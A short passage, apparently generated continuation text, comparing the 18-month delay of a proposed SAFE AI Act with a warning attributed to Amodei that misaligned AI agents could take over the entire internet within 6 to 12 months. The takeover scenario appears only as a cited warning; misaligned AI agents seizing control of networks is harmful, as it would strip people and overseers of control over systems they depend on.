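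Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after passage. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Even if Congress had passed the act in early December 2026, most of it would not have taken effect until June 2028, about nine months after that period ended.
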